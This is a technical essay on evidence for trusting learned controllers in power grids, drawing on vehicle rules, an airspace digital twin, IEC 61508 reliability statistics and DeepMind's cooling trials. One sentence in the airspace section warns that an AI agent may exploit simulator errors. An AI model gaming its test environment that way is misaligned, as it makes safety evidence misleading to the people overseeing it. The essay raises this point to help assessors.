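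In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. A manufacturer must run an audited safety management system and show that its vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. It must also show that its test tools, including virtual ones, are credible.

*ADS* (2026), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), summarises the procedure. The manufacturer tests the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and assembles the results into a safety case, a documented argument that the system can do the whole driving task safely. After the vehicles go on sale, the manufacturer monitors and reports on their performance. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* says the draft applied the credibility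 requirement to track and road tests as well as to simulation. This is sensible because an empty track, like a simulator, can misrepresent a city street.

rFpro's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, from a company that sells driving simulators, describes what the draft required for a virtual test. Manufacturers have to document the range of conditions their tools cover, their assumptions, their sources of uncertainty and estimates of numerical error. They also have to explain any mismatch between simulated and real results. The authorities then judge whether the tests are suitable, and can demand demonstrations, audits or further tests, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

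The rules have two legal forms, and neither takes effect everywhere at once. One is a global technical regulation, which each participating country is expected to write into its own law, in whole or in part (NHTSA, *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). The other is a UN Regulation for approving types of vehicle. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object to this regulation, which will be blocked if more than a fifth of them do. It therefore cannot come into force before the end of January 2027, although UN News reported that it would do so within about a month.

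These rules build on earlier ones. A UN rule on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, already had an annex on the credibility of virtual test tools, and the European Commission's rule on automated driving included criteria for such tools. In November 2026, Highways News reported a new ISO standard that gives developers and regulators a common way to show that virtual tests are trustworthy (*First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*).

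According to the session reports with UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), a co-chair of the group that drafted the rules for automated vehicles said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and reporting after launch than on strict pass-or-fail criteria. This approach suits a product sold in large numbers. If 1,000 automated cars each met one hazardous situation a month, the manufacturer would have 12,000 reports within a year. But the regional grid has two emergencies a year, and the first bad one could affect every customer.

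The driving rules also require an automated vehicle to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. The regional grid operator could adapt this standard by requiring the learned controller to do at least as well as the existing hand-written scheme in every class of emergency, so that good results in easy cases could not make up for worse results in hard ones.

### Applying the steps to the regional grid

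The regional operator could begin with a narrow question, such as whether the controller will keep the frequency above 49 hertz and every line within its rating if the region loses its largest power station at any level of demand up to last winter's peak. The context of use might be that the operator will use simulator results and hardware-in-the-loop tests to decide whether the controller can operate breakers without human approval. Influence and consequence would then both be high, so the operator should set the highest targets for evidence.

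Ranking the phenomena would show which ones need the most effort. In the first few seconds after the grid loses a power station, the frequency depends mostly on how generators, inverters and customers' equipment respond. Power lines take minutes to heat up, so the thermal model can be cruder when studying those seconds. It becomes important when the operator asks whether the lines will stay within their ratings for the next half-hour.

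The uncertainty step is harder. Suppose the simulator predicts that the frequency will fall to 49.35 hertz, which leaves a margin of 0.35 hertz. Engineers estimate that errors in the demand model could change the result by 0.2 hertz, errors in inverter settings by another 0.2, and errors in the generator models by 0.1. If these errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is √(0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1²), or 0.3 hertz, and the controller passes. If all three errors tend to be large in the same direction during a severe cold spell, the total could reach 0.5 hertz and the controller would fail. The operator would need recordings from severe cold spells to know which calculation to use.

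| Step | Evidence the operator could produce | Evidence it could not produce |
|---|---|---|
| Question and context of use | A written question for each named emergency | A question that covers unforeseen emergencies |
| Model risk | Ratings of influence and consequence | A well-measured probability of a regional blackout |
| Ranking phenomena | A ranked list, checked by varying the simulator's inputs | Assurance that the list omits nothing important |
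| Separate tests | Bench tests of relays, inverters and appliances; staged tests at power stations | Tests of all the equipment customers have connected |
| Whole-system tests | Replays of past disturbances; hardware-in-the-loop tests | A deliberately staged regional emergency |
| Scaling | A small laboratory grid with generators and lines in proportion | A scaled-down version of the region's customers and control rooms |
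| Uncertainty | Error ranges for conditions already recorded | Measured errors for conditions more severe than any recorded |
| Reporting after launch | A log of every action and every near miss | Enough emergencies for an early verdict |

Most of the evidence in the middle column is affordable, and some already exists. Planners compare simulators with recorded disturbances, as the North American standards for grid models now require. The missing evidence is mainly from tests of the whole system under severe conditions, which reactor and vehicle makers can at least approximate with physical experiments.

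### Why grids have no test rig or test track

A reactor test rig provides good evidence partly because its builders have drawings of the reactor, and the water and steel in the rig follow the same physical laws as those in the plant. Cars are even easier to test, since engineers can drive the entire vehicle at a dummy pedestrian on a track. A continental power grid can't be tested this way, because there is no spare grid and nobody would allow a deliberate blackout on the one in use.

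The obstacle to building a smaller grid is not the physics of generators, which scales well. When a grid suddenly loses part of its supply, its frequency initially falls at a rate of

f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the lost power and S is the total rated capacity of the generators still connected. H is the inertia constant, the number of seconds for which the energy in their spinning parts could supply their full rated output. If a 50-hertz region with 10,000 megawatts of generators and an H of 4 seconds loses 1,000 megawatts, the frequency begins to fall by 0.625 hertz per second. A 100-kilowatt laboratory grid with the same H would respond identically to the loss of 10 kilowatts.

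The laboratory's engineers would also have to reproduce the region's motors, solar inverters, relay settings and control room decisions in the right proportions. NERC's survey found that even plant owners' model files often differ from the settings in the field, so the engineers often would not know what to copy. A rig built from those files would contain the same mistakes as a simulator built from them, and their results could match and still be wrong.

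An island's grid or a large factory's network is probably the nearest thing to a test track. It has real customers and equipment, and its owner may be able to arrange backup supplies for a test. But it has no lines hundreds of kilometres long, so it could not reproduce the slow swings between regions that broke up the western grid in 1996.

A grid operator can rely more heavily on recorded events than a reactor designer can, provided that the claim stays close to the conditions in the recordings. The NRC generally treats recordings of real plant events as supporting evidence only, because a plant's instruments are not usually detailed enough to test individual parts of a model. It makes an exception where the instruments have adequate resolution. Phasor measurement units may well meet that condition for the electrical side of a grid, and grids have far more minor disturbances than reactors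 have accidents.

### Admitting verdicts from learned simulators

All of these procedures were developed for models that engineers build from known equations. Oefinger and colleagues argue that a simulator that learned its behaviour from data must meet additional criteria before its results for a controller can count as safety evidence. They propose five levels, and a simulator has to satisfy each one before moving to the next.

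| Level | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| 0 | The simulated world looks realistic and stays coherent over time |
| 1 | Different actions produce correspondingly different outcomes |
| 2 | The simulator is valid within declared conditions and for a declared length of time, and it detects and refuses cases outside them |
| 3 | Testers can detect failures at and beyond those limits, and tell whether the simulator or the controller caused them |
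| 4 | Within the declared conditions, good results in simulation predict good results in reality |

Only a pass at level 4 counts as evidence that a controller is safe. Oefinger and colleagues tested two learned driving simulators, Vista and Epona, at the lower levels, using 400 video clips and commands for eight kinds of manoeuvre. Both satisfied level 1 because they carried out the commanded manoeuvre more often than the one time in eight expected by chance. Vista did so in 33 per cent of runs and Epona in 54 per cent, which is still poor for a test tool. Vista's simulated car ended within 3 metres of the commanded endpoint in only 8 per cent of runs, and Epona's in 28 per cent.

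They also measured how long the simulated car stayed close to the commanded path. The average error stayed within half a lane's width for 1.6 seconds in Vista and 3.2 seconds in Epona. Level 2 also requires comparing the simulators' reactions with measured vehicle physics, which they did not do, so neither simulator reached that level. A grid twin with a similar time limit could perhaps test a load-shedding decision that takes effect in under a second, but not the aftermath. In 1996, power swings on the western grid went on for more than a minute before the grid broke up.

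Level 4 needs a stricter test than the correlation that Oefinger and colleagues propose. A simulator that always predicts line loadings 10 percentage points too low would correlate perfectly with reality. But it would show 95 per cent when the real line is at 105, so a controller that overloads the line could pass the test. A grid operator should therefore also measure the size of the errors, especially near the safety limit.

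Even the correlation would be hard to establish. The regional operator would need about ten years to collect 20 emergencies in which to compare simulated and real results. If the correlation were 0.8, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.55 to 0.92. At the lower end, the simulator would explain less than a third of the variation in real outcomes. An operator could collect enough cases within weeks for a building's heating or a data center's cooling, because comparable events happen every day.

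Oefinger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the five proposed levels are sufficient or in the right order. The levels are still useful for infrastructure because they make clear that a twin that closely reproduces yesterday's sensor readings has reached only something comparable to level 0.

### The UK airspace twin

Air traffic control is closer to grid control than driving is, because one controller manages many moving parts across a region and cannot stop the system to test an idea. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes a twin of the airspace managed from the London Area Control Centre. The team comes from the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the company that provides air traffic control there. It used records of more than 20 million flights to build the twin, in order to train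 and test AI agents that give instructions to aircraft.

The twin combines physical equations for aircraft performance with a learned model of how thrust, drag and speed vary in practice, so it can generate many plausible descents from the same starting point, some faster or slower than usual. When used for reinforcement learning, it runs up to 200 times faster than real time in the simplest scenarios.

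Pepper and colleagues found no comprehensive framework for assuring digital twins in air traffic management, and no detailed published standards for machine-learning models in that field, so they built their own assurance case. An assurance case starts with a broad claim, such as that the twin is accurate enough to train agents, and divides it into narrower claims until each has specific evidence to support it. One narrower claim is that the twin reproduces the descents of a Boeing 737-800, the most common aircraft in the modelled airspace.

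The team checked the twin's most likely predictions for that aircraft against a week of real traffic from July 2019. The average error was 16.8 knots in airspeed and 566 feet per minute in rate of descent, compared with 23.0 knots and 1,009 feet per minute for the industry's standard model. The twin is clearly more accurate, but if an error of 566 feet per minute persisted, in two minutes it would exceed 1,000 feet, the usual vertical separation between aircraft. A safe agent would have to allow for that uncertainty.

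The team also checked whether the twin produced a realistic spread of descents. The simulated times for an aircraft to reach the bottom of its descent would have to shift by an average of 31.8 seconds to match the real distribution. Pepper and colleagues admit that such figures are difficult to interpret. The figures would be more useful if a regulator set a limit, but none has yet done so for a twin of this kind.

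Another test used 31 exercises from the course NATS gives trainee controllers. Trainees had completed each exercise 32 times on the college's simulator, giving different instructions each time. The team fed those instructions into the twin and compared its aircraft positions with the simulator's every six seconds. In all 31 exercises, the average error was well below the instructors' suggested limits of 500 feet vertically and 2.5 nautical miles horizontally.

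The trainees started from the same situations but acted differently, so this test covers a range of actions that ordinary operating records often lack. Grid operators could collect similar data from their own training simulators. However, the comparison shows only that the twin matches the college's simulator, not that either matches real aircraft. The averages could also hide a few large errors when two aircraft are closest.

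The team then had qualified assessors examine AI agents in the twin much as they would examine trainees, with three half-hour runs per agent. In January 2025 the assessors rated an agent that followed hand-written rules unsatisfactory in all four areas of competence. By August its developers had improved it enough to be satisfactory in three. A grid operator could use similar examinations for slow decisions, such as rerouting power around planned maintenance, where experts have time to ask what the controller plans to do. They would be less useful for load shedding, which can finish before an assessor has seen the first reading.

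Pepper and colleagues leave radio failures and airspace incursions to future work, though they agree that a comprehensive safety evaluation would consider them. They present the twin as a platform for development and do not propose putting an agent in charge of live traffic on this evidence. So far they have assessed the twin by itself, and they say it is unclear whether regulators should assure a twin and its agents separately or together.

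Because an AI agent may exploit errors in the simulator, an assessor would have to examine the twin again under the agent's own instructions, even if the twin is accurate for the instructions human controllers normally give. The assessor would also have to repeat the work whenever developers retrained the agent or updated the twin.

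## What a record of trouble-free operation can prove

An operator can also judge a controller by its record on real equipment, which avoids depending on a simulator. Engineers call a component "proven in use" if they accept it as safe based on its operating record. A utility might reason this way about a relay that has worked for thirty years. The argument is sound in principle, but it needs far more operating history than most people would guess, and a learned controller's history can easily stop being valid evidence.

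### Proven in use under IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety-related control systems. Developers normally follow its rules from the start of a project. A component developed some other way can qualify on its operating history instead, as Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* explains.

Cristal Standards (2026) lists strict conditions for relying on an operating record: a documented and stable history, an operating environment that matches the new application, no significant design changes during the period, and the recording and investigation of every field failure. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2021) adds a count of device hours, a log of firmware revisions, and failure data that separate dangerous failures from safe ones.

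The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, with each level covering a range of dangerous failure rates. The rate is per hour for functions that run continuously or act often, and per demand for functions that have to act less than once a year. The table shows how much failure-free history would support each level at 95 per cent confidence.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours needed | Failures per demand | Clean demands needed |
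|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 to 3 million | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 30 to 300 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million to 30 million | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 300 to 3,000 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million to 300 million | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 3,000 to 30,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million to 3 billion | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 to 300,000 |

The smaller number in each pair is enough to show that a component just reaches the level. The standard's statistical annex uses the larger one, so it requires 30 million trouble-free hours for SIL 2. Analog Devices suggests this may be because one component should account for only a tenth of the failures allowed for the whole safety function.

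The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Voting on parts of a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). According to the summary of changes from IEC (2026), the statistical annex will have new wording, explanations and examples on "proven in use". The part on software will extend the rules for reusing existing software to the two most demanding levels, and IEC has added requirements for regression testing (rerunning old tests after a change).

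Learned components still have no settled place in these standards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) says that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements. According to BSI, Britain's standards body, a fuller series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will cover both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that guard an AI system. The series was still in preparation this year, and comments on a committee draft of its worked examples closed in April.

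### How long a record has to be

Suppose a controller fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, whatever has happened before. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). A tester who wants confidence C, say 95 per cent, needs a record so long that a controller with a failure rate of λ would produce it only 5 per cent of the time. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 1 − C gives:

T = −ln(1 − C)/λ

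To show with 95 per cent confidence that a controller fails less than once per 100,000 hours, a tester needs about 300,000 failure-free hours, or 34 years at one site. The factor of 3 comes from −ln(0.05). At 99 per cent confidence, the test would take 53 years. This failure rate only just meets SIL 1.

A single failure lengthens the required record to a total of about 474,000 hours, or 54 years. According to Analog Devices, some engineers reject even this longer record and insist on fixing the fault and starting the count again.

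Real claims of this kind can sound stronger than they are. Loebl (2013), in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, recalls evaluating an American company's argument that its software could be used in new nuclear reactors because it had run for four or five decades without a failure. If a single copy had run for 45 years, the formula would rule out only failure rates above about one in 130,000 hours. Many copies would have made the case stronger, provided that someone would have noticed any failure.

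Missed failures weaken the result. If staff record only half of all failures, the tester needs twice the history, or 68 years in the example. Analog Devices points out that backup equipment can hide a failure, that people tolerate software glitches and that minor faults often go unreported. On a grid, an emergency that backup relays resolved would look like a success for the controller unless someone also logged what the relays did.

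The assumption of a constant failure rate is also hard to defend over such a long period. A 34-year record ending today would have begun in 1992, before most of the solar farms and batteries now connected to power grids were built, so its early years would come from a controller running on a different grid.

### Counting emergencies instead of hours

Hours of trouble-free operation are a poor measure for a controller whose main job is to act in an emergency, because it could run for decades without facing one. The tester should instead count the emergencies it has faced.

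The arithmetic is the same as for the 10,000 simulated passes. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the controller fails in fewer than one emergency in ten, the tester needs to see it handle 29 emergencies in a row without failing. A controller that failed in one emergency in ten would have a 0.9ⁿ chance of handling n in a row, and 29 is the smallest n for which that chance is no more than 0.05. If the emergency comes once every five years, as the loss of a region's largest power station during a cold spell might, collecting 29 takes 145 years.

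The regional operator has two emergencies a year, counting all kinds, so it could collect 29 in about 15 years. But most of those would be fairly mild, and a failure rate below one in ten is a weak claim for a system that is supposed to prevent blackouts. To show a rate below one in 1,000, the operator would need 2,995 emergencies without a failure, which would take about 1,500 years.

Counting trouble-free hours can badly overstate the evidence about how a controller handles severe emergencies. If such emergencies occur about once every five years, the 34-year record would contain about seven. Success in all seven would rule out only failure rates above 35 per cent in those emergencies. A controller that fails in a third of severe emergencies could therefore still produce the clean record that supports a rate below one failure per 100,000 hours.

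### The limits of testing for very high reliability

Researchers in aviation and computing reached a similar conclusion in the early 1990s. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, considers a flight computer whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. A computer that just met this requirement would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. If 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

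Finding and fixing faults does not shorten the testing enough. Butler and Finelli used failure data from six experimental programs to extrapolate how the failure rate would fall as engineers removed more bugs. For each program, finding just the last bug that had to be removed would take at least 45,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that progress in reliability slows because the faults that cause frequent errors show up early, and those that remain rarely cause errors. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in every 5,000 years of running.

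They also asked what someone with no prior opinion should believe after watching a system run for t₀ hours without failure. In their analysis, the probability that it will run for a further t hours is:

t₀/(t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so after 34 years without a failure, such an observer should give the controller only an even chance of lasting another 34.

The mathematics is hard to dispute, but the aircraft target is much stricter than the regional operator would plausibly require. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back and deny that they had set a numerical limit for all software. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can collect about it.

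Butler and Finelli themselves note that if a system receives only one input a day, and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could reach even the aircraft target in 1.3 years. That could suit a controller that sets a water utility's pumping schedule each morning, but the tests would have to run in a simulator, because nobody can run a real water network through a day in a tenth of a second. Littlewood and Strigini point out in their 2011 article that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubt is now whether the test set-up, and its method of telling a pass from a failure, can be trusted. For infrastructure, that doubt includes every premise about the simulator.

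### Using prior evidence

One reply to these arguments is that an operator rarely starts from ignorance. The controller has passed simulated tests, and engineers know something about how its developers work. Bayesian statistics can combine such evidence with a field record. The operator first assigns a probability to each possibility, then updates those probabilities after each emergency.

Suppose the operator thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the simulator is right and the controller fails in one emergency in 1,000, and a 20 per cent chance that the simulator is wrong and the controller fails in 30 per cent of emergencies. Before any field experience, the chance of failure in the next emergency is about 6 per cent. Ten emergencies without a failure, which would take five years, reduce it to about 0.3 per cent, because a controller that fails in 30 per cent of emergencies would probably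 have failed by then.

A short field record can expose a gross error in the simulator, but it barely tests for a smaller one that still matters. If the simulator hid a failure rate of 2 per cent per emergency, the controller would still handle ten emergencies without failure about 82 per cent of the time. Ten successes would therefore lower the operator's probability that the simulator is wrong only from 20 to 17 per cent.

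The result also depends on the 80 per cent figure, which is a judgement. Littlewood and Strigini insist that strong prior beliefs need a scientific foundation, and they found that past success with a development method provides little of one. If an observer starts with no opinion about a method and it then succeeds in all of n projects, the probability that it succeeds in the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the chance that the next project fails is still one in 12.

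In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue for treating an expert's doubt formally, because it is rarely possible to be certain of a safety claim. For example, if an engineer is 95 per cent sure that a controller fails in at most one emergency in 100, there is a 5 per cent chance that the claim is wrong and, at worst, that the controller always fails. The chance of failure in the next emergency could then be as high as about 6 per cent, mostly because of the doubt.

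Another reply is to set a modest reliability target for the software and add other safeguards. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needs greater reliability must have separate safety mechanisms. An operator with a trusted fallback control could similarly accept weaker evidence about the learned controller, as long as the two were unlikely to fail in the same emergency.

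### Pooling the records of many sites

A fleet of identical controllers builds up operating experience faster than a single one. Together, 34 sites could record 300,000 hours in about a year. If each site has a severe emergency every five years, 29 sites would record 29 emergencies in five years, whereas one site would need 145 years. Engineers know from this kind of combined record that some complex products are extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite the Bell system's telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

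Pooling records across sites works if every site has the same failure rate and the sites fail independently. Grids, water networks and data networks all differ from place to place, so the first assumption is doubtful. Suppose 100 utilities use the same controller. On 95 grids it never fails, but on five with an unusual layout it fails in half of all emergencies. The average failure rate is 2.5 per cent, and the fleet has a 48 per cent chance of handling 29 randomly placed emergencies without a failure. The claim that the controller fails in fewer than one emergency in ten would be true of the fleet as a whole but badly wrong for those five grids.

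A utility should therefore ask how much of the pooled record comes from systems like its own. If only three of the 29 emergencies occurred on similar systems, they can rule out only failure rates above 63 per cent. Engineers can argue that the other 26 are relevant too, but they would need to know which features of a grid affect the controller's decisions, and this is often unclear for a neural network.

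Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) are stricter still. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, they argue that the statistics apply only if the software's future inputs have the same distribution as its past ones, not merely a similar one. In one of their examples, a particular combination of inputs puts a program into a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its job. That combination never occurs in the recorded history, so the program looks perfect until it is moved to a site where the combination sometimes occurs.

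They also describe software whose developer had assured assessors that it did not depend on satellite navigation signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. A fleet record would not have revealed this dependence if no site had ever lost the signal.

Hardly any control system could meet a demand for identical inputs, and Ladkin and Littlewood doubt that anyone could demonstrate it in practice. It is more practical to count unfamiliar cases as possible failures. If the record shows a failure rate below 10 per cent in familiar emergencies, and 5 per cent of future emergencies will be unlike any in the record, the overall rate could be as high as 14.5 per cent. The operator still has to estimate the 5 per cent figure, which is difficult for events that have never happened.

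Shared flaws are a bigger problem for pooling. Suppose 50 sites run the same policy for 6,000 hours each, or about eight months, without a failure, for a total of 300,000 hours. If the sites fail independently at a rate of one failure per 100,000 hours each, the formula gives a 5 per cent chance of such a record. Now suppose all the failures come from one flaw that strikes every site at the same moment, for example when a clock reaches a certain value. Each site still fails once per 100,000 hours on average, but the chance of eight months without a failure is 94 per cent, because the 50 sites together provide only as much evidence as one site running for 6,000 hours.

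Copies of a learned policy share every flaw of this kind because they contain the same numbers. A shared failure would also do more damage, since neighbouring regions could not help one another. Weather can similarly reduce how much a count of emergencies proves. If 29 emergencies came from only five storms, and sites hit by the same storm tend to succeed or fail together, the record may provide little more evidence than five trials without a failure, which would rule out only failure rates above 45 per cent.

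### Why retraining breaks the record

A "proven in use" claim applies to one version of a component. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a faulty repair can make software, so even after a small fix, the earlier record may no longer count. With hand-written control software, engineers can at least compare the old and new code. If the change affects only how a relay reports its temperature, they can argue that its trip decisions are the same as before.

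No such argument applies to a retrained neural network, because retraining can change every adjustable number at once. The new policy may score better on average but behave differently in a rare emergency. An operator that retrains its controllers every month would need about 410 sites to collect 300,000 hours on one version. If each site has two emergencies a year, the operator would need 174 sites to collect 29 emergencies in that month.

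The old record can still provide evidence about the new policy. Engineers can feed it the recorded emergencies and check whether it chooses the same actions as the old policy. If it does in 27 of 29 emergencies, the outcomes of those 27 would presumably have been the same, and the engineers can cautiously count the other two as failures. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises from just under 10 per cent to about 20 per cent, which is still better than starting with no record. The comparison has to cover every step of each emergency, because one different action can put the grid into a state that the recording does not contain.

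If a controller keeps learning while it operates, its record does not describe a single fixed version. ISO/IEC's technical report warns that continued learning moves a system away from its tested behaviour, and that training on a growing amount of ordinary data can make a model neglect extreme but critical conditions. A long period without trouble would then lengthen the clean record while making the controller less prepared for an emergency. An operator that wants to use this record as evidence should therefore freeze the policy and treat each update as a new component until someone has compared it with the previous version.

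### What hours in shadow mode count for

In shadow mode, a controller receives live data and records its choices, but nobody carries them out. A utility can therefore run a learned controller for years without risk, and may be tempted to count those hours towards the 300,000.

Hours in shadow mode, where the controller's commands are recorded but not carried out, can support some claims. If the controller runs on its final hardware, a year in shadow mode is good evidence about how often it crashes, answers too late or receives data it cannot read. It can also reveal choices that are wrong however the system would have responded, such as an order to energise a line on which a crew is working, which is enough on its own to reject a controller.

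Like any other operating record, shadow hours cannot show what would have happened if someone had taken a different action. If the controller suggests a different action from the one staff take during a burst main, the utility would need a simulator to judge the suggestion.

A controller in shadow mode also receives the wrong inputs if it would run the system outside the system's usual range. Suppose staff keep a storage tank at least 60 per cent full, but the controller would let it fall to 20 per cent. By Ladkin and Littlewood's condition, no number of shadow hours would support a claim about how the controller handles levels below 60 per cent.

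An emergency in shadow mode counts as a real trial only if the controller chose the same action as the staff at every step. If an emergency takes five decisions and the controller agrees with each one 80 per cent of the time, independently, it will match the whole sequence in about a third of cases, so twenty emergencies would yield six or seven trials. The controller would have changed nothing in those trials, so they are weak evidence for the new strategies that make it worth buying. To collect evidence about those strategies, the operator has to let the controller act, first in staged trials where people can limit the damage.

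## Google DeepMind's data center cooling controller

Google gave a learned controller control of its data center cooling in stages. The controller first made recommendations to staff, then ran the cooling directly within narrow limits. Its developers at DeepMind later tried a similar controller in other companies' buildings, with no accurate simulator to train or test it in. The case therefore shows how far live operation can justify trust in a learned controller.

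### From advice to direct control

Large data centers cool their servers with pumps, cooling towers and chillers (industrial refrigeration machines). Google began applying machine learning to this equipment's settings in 2014. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks trained on records from thousands of sensors. Some networks predicted how different settings would affect the site's energy efficiency. Others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system would not recommend settings that broke an operating limit.

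In a live test, the recommendations cut cooling energy by 40 per cent. The published evidence is a graph of one "typical day", on which efficiency improved when staff switched the recommendations on and worsened when they switched them off. The recommendations therefore probably caused the improvement, but one day of data cannot show how the saving would vary over a year.

The saving was also a smaller share of the whole site's electricity. Overhead, which is all electricity not used by the servers, fell by 15 per cent. If overhead is a tenth of what the servers use, that reduction equals about 1.4 per cent of the site's total.

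Staff told the developers that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, so Google automated the job. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains that the system takes a reading of the plant every five minutes, predicts the effects of possible actions and sends its choice to the plant's local control system. Energy use per unit of cooling was 12 per cent below the historical level when direct control began, and around 30 per cent below it nine months later.

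Gamble and Gao credit the improvement to an increase in training examples from roughly 12 million to over 80 million. But they compare the controller with the sites' performance before AI control, so changes in weather, server load or equipment could explain part of the gain.

### The eight safety mechanisms

Gamble and Gao list eight mechanisms that protect the plant from a bad decision.

| Mechanism | What it does |
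|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Discards actions whose effects the system cannot predict confidently |
| Two-layer verification | Checks each action against safety limits in the cloud, then again at the plant |
| Continuous monitoring | Watches for broken safety limits |
| Automatic failover | Puts the plant in a neutral state if the controller breaks a limit |
| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during a failover |
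| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud software in contact with the plant |
| Rules as backup | Lets the plant's hand-written controls take over |
| Human override | Lets staff overrule the controller at any time |

Only one of the safeguards, uncertainty estimation, depends directly on the quality of the learned predictions. Most of the others would work just as well with a poor controller, so operators could let the system act before they knew how good it was. Google also gave up some energy savings for safety by restricting the controller to a narrower operating range, which it planned to widen as the technology matured.

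### Alternating days in two buildings

The most detailed public evidence comes from trials outside Google's own sites. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) reports trials that DeepMind and Google ran with Trane Technologies, which supplies building control systems. They took place at a university plant that cooled several campus buildings and at a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

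*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies these trials as reinforcement learning, but not Google's data center system, because that system lacks a public primary source. Luo and colleagues come close to providing one, since they describe their core reinforcement learning algorithm as similar to the one used in the data centers. Both systems are learned controllers, whether or not the data center system counts as reinforcement learning.

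At each site, the new controller and Trane's hand-written one ran the plant on alternate days for three months, so that both operated under similar weather and demand patterns. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each handover, because the plant was still responding to the previous controller's actions. They then grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, and compared the controllers only within each group.

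A hypothetical example shows why the sorting matters. Suppose the old controller uses 300 kilowatts in cool hours and 600 in hot ones, while the new one uses 270 and 570. If 60 per cent of the new controller's hours are cool, but only 40 per cent of the old one's, the new controller averages 390 kilowatts and the old one 480, an apparent saving of 19 per cent. The saving is actually 10 per cent in cool hours and 5 per cent in hot ones, or 7.5 per cent if cool and hot hours count equally.

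With these corrections, the learned controller saved about 9 per cent of the plant's energy on the campus and 13 per cent in the mixed-use building. The hand-written controls were a strong baseline because engineers had tuned them before the trial. This result is better evidence of a saving than Google's comparison with past performance.

The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high load. Luo and colleagues suggest that the controller has fewer useful choices when equipment is running near its capacity. The controller also improved during the trials, but the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from extra data, software fixes or cooler autumn weather.

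### Predicting well while ignoring the controls

Luo and colleagues had less than a year of records from the hand-written controller. That controller always took the same action in the same situation, and many of its settings hardly changed. Their first models predicted energy use well from the weather and the state of the plant, but the predictions often didn't depend on the control actions at all.

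Such a model can look excellent on ordinary records. Suppose changes in weather and demand typically shift a plant's power use by 100 kilowatts, while the small changes staff made to one temperature setting typically shift it by only 2 kilowatts. A model that ignores the setting can still explain 99.96 per cent of the variation. But for any given weather and demand, it will predict the same power use at every setting, so a controller that relies on it has no basis for choosing one.

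The team found the fault with sensitivity tests. They took a recorded situation, changed one action, held everything else fixed and checked whether the predicted energy use changed as it should. At a cooling load of about 700 kilowatts, for example, running two chillers uses more energy than running one. At about 2,800 kilowatts, two chillers use less. The team compiled a few dozen such relationships from experts' knowledge and plant records, then combined the results into a single score:

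score = average of |predicted change − expected change| / s

Here s is a scale chosen for each relationship so that large quantities do not dominate the score, and a lower score is better. If the expected change is 20 kilowatts and s is also 20, a model that ignores the action scores 1 on that test. This score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

To make the models respond to the controls, the researchers reduced the sensor inputs from 176 to 50, accepting that this sometimes increased ordinary prediction errors. The models still could not learn how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use until the researchers trained them only on data from the learned controller's own operation. The old controller had produced about ten times as much data, but with too little variation in its actions.

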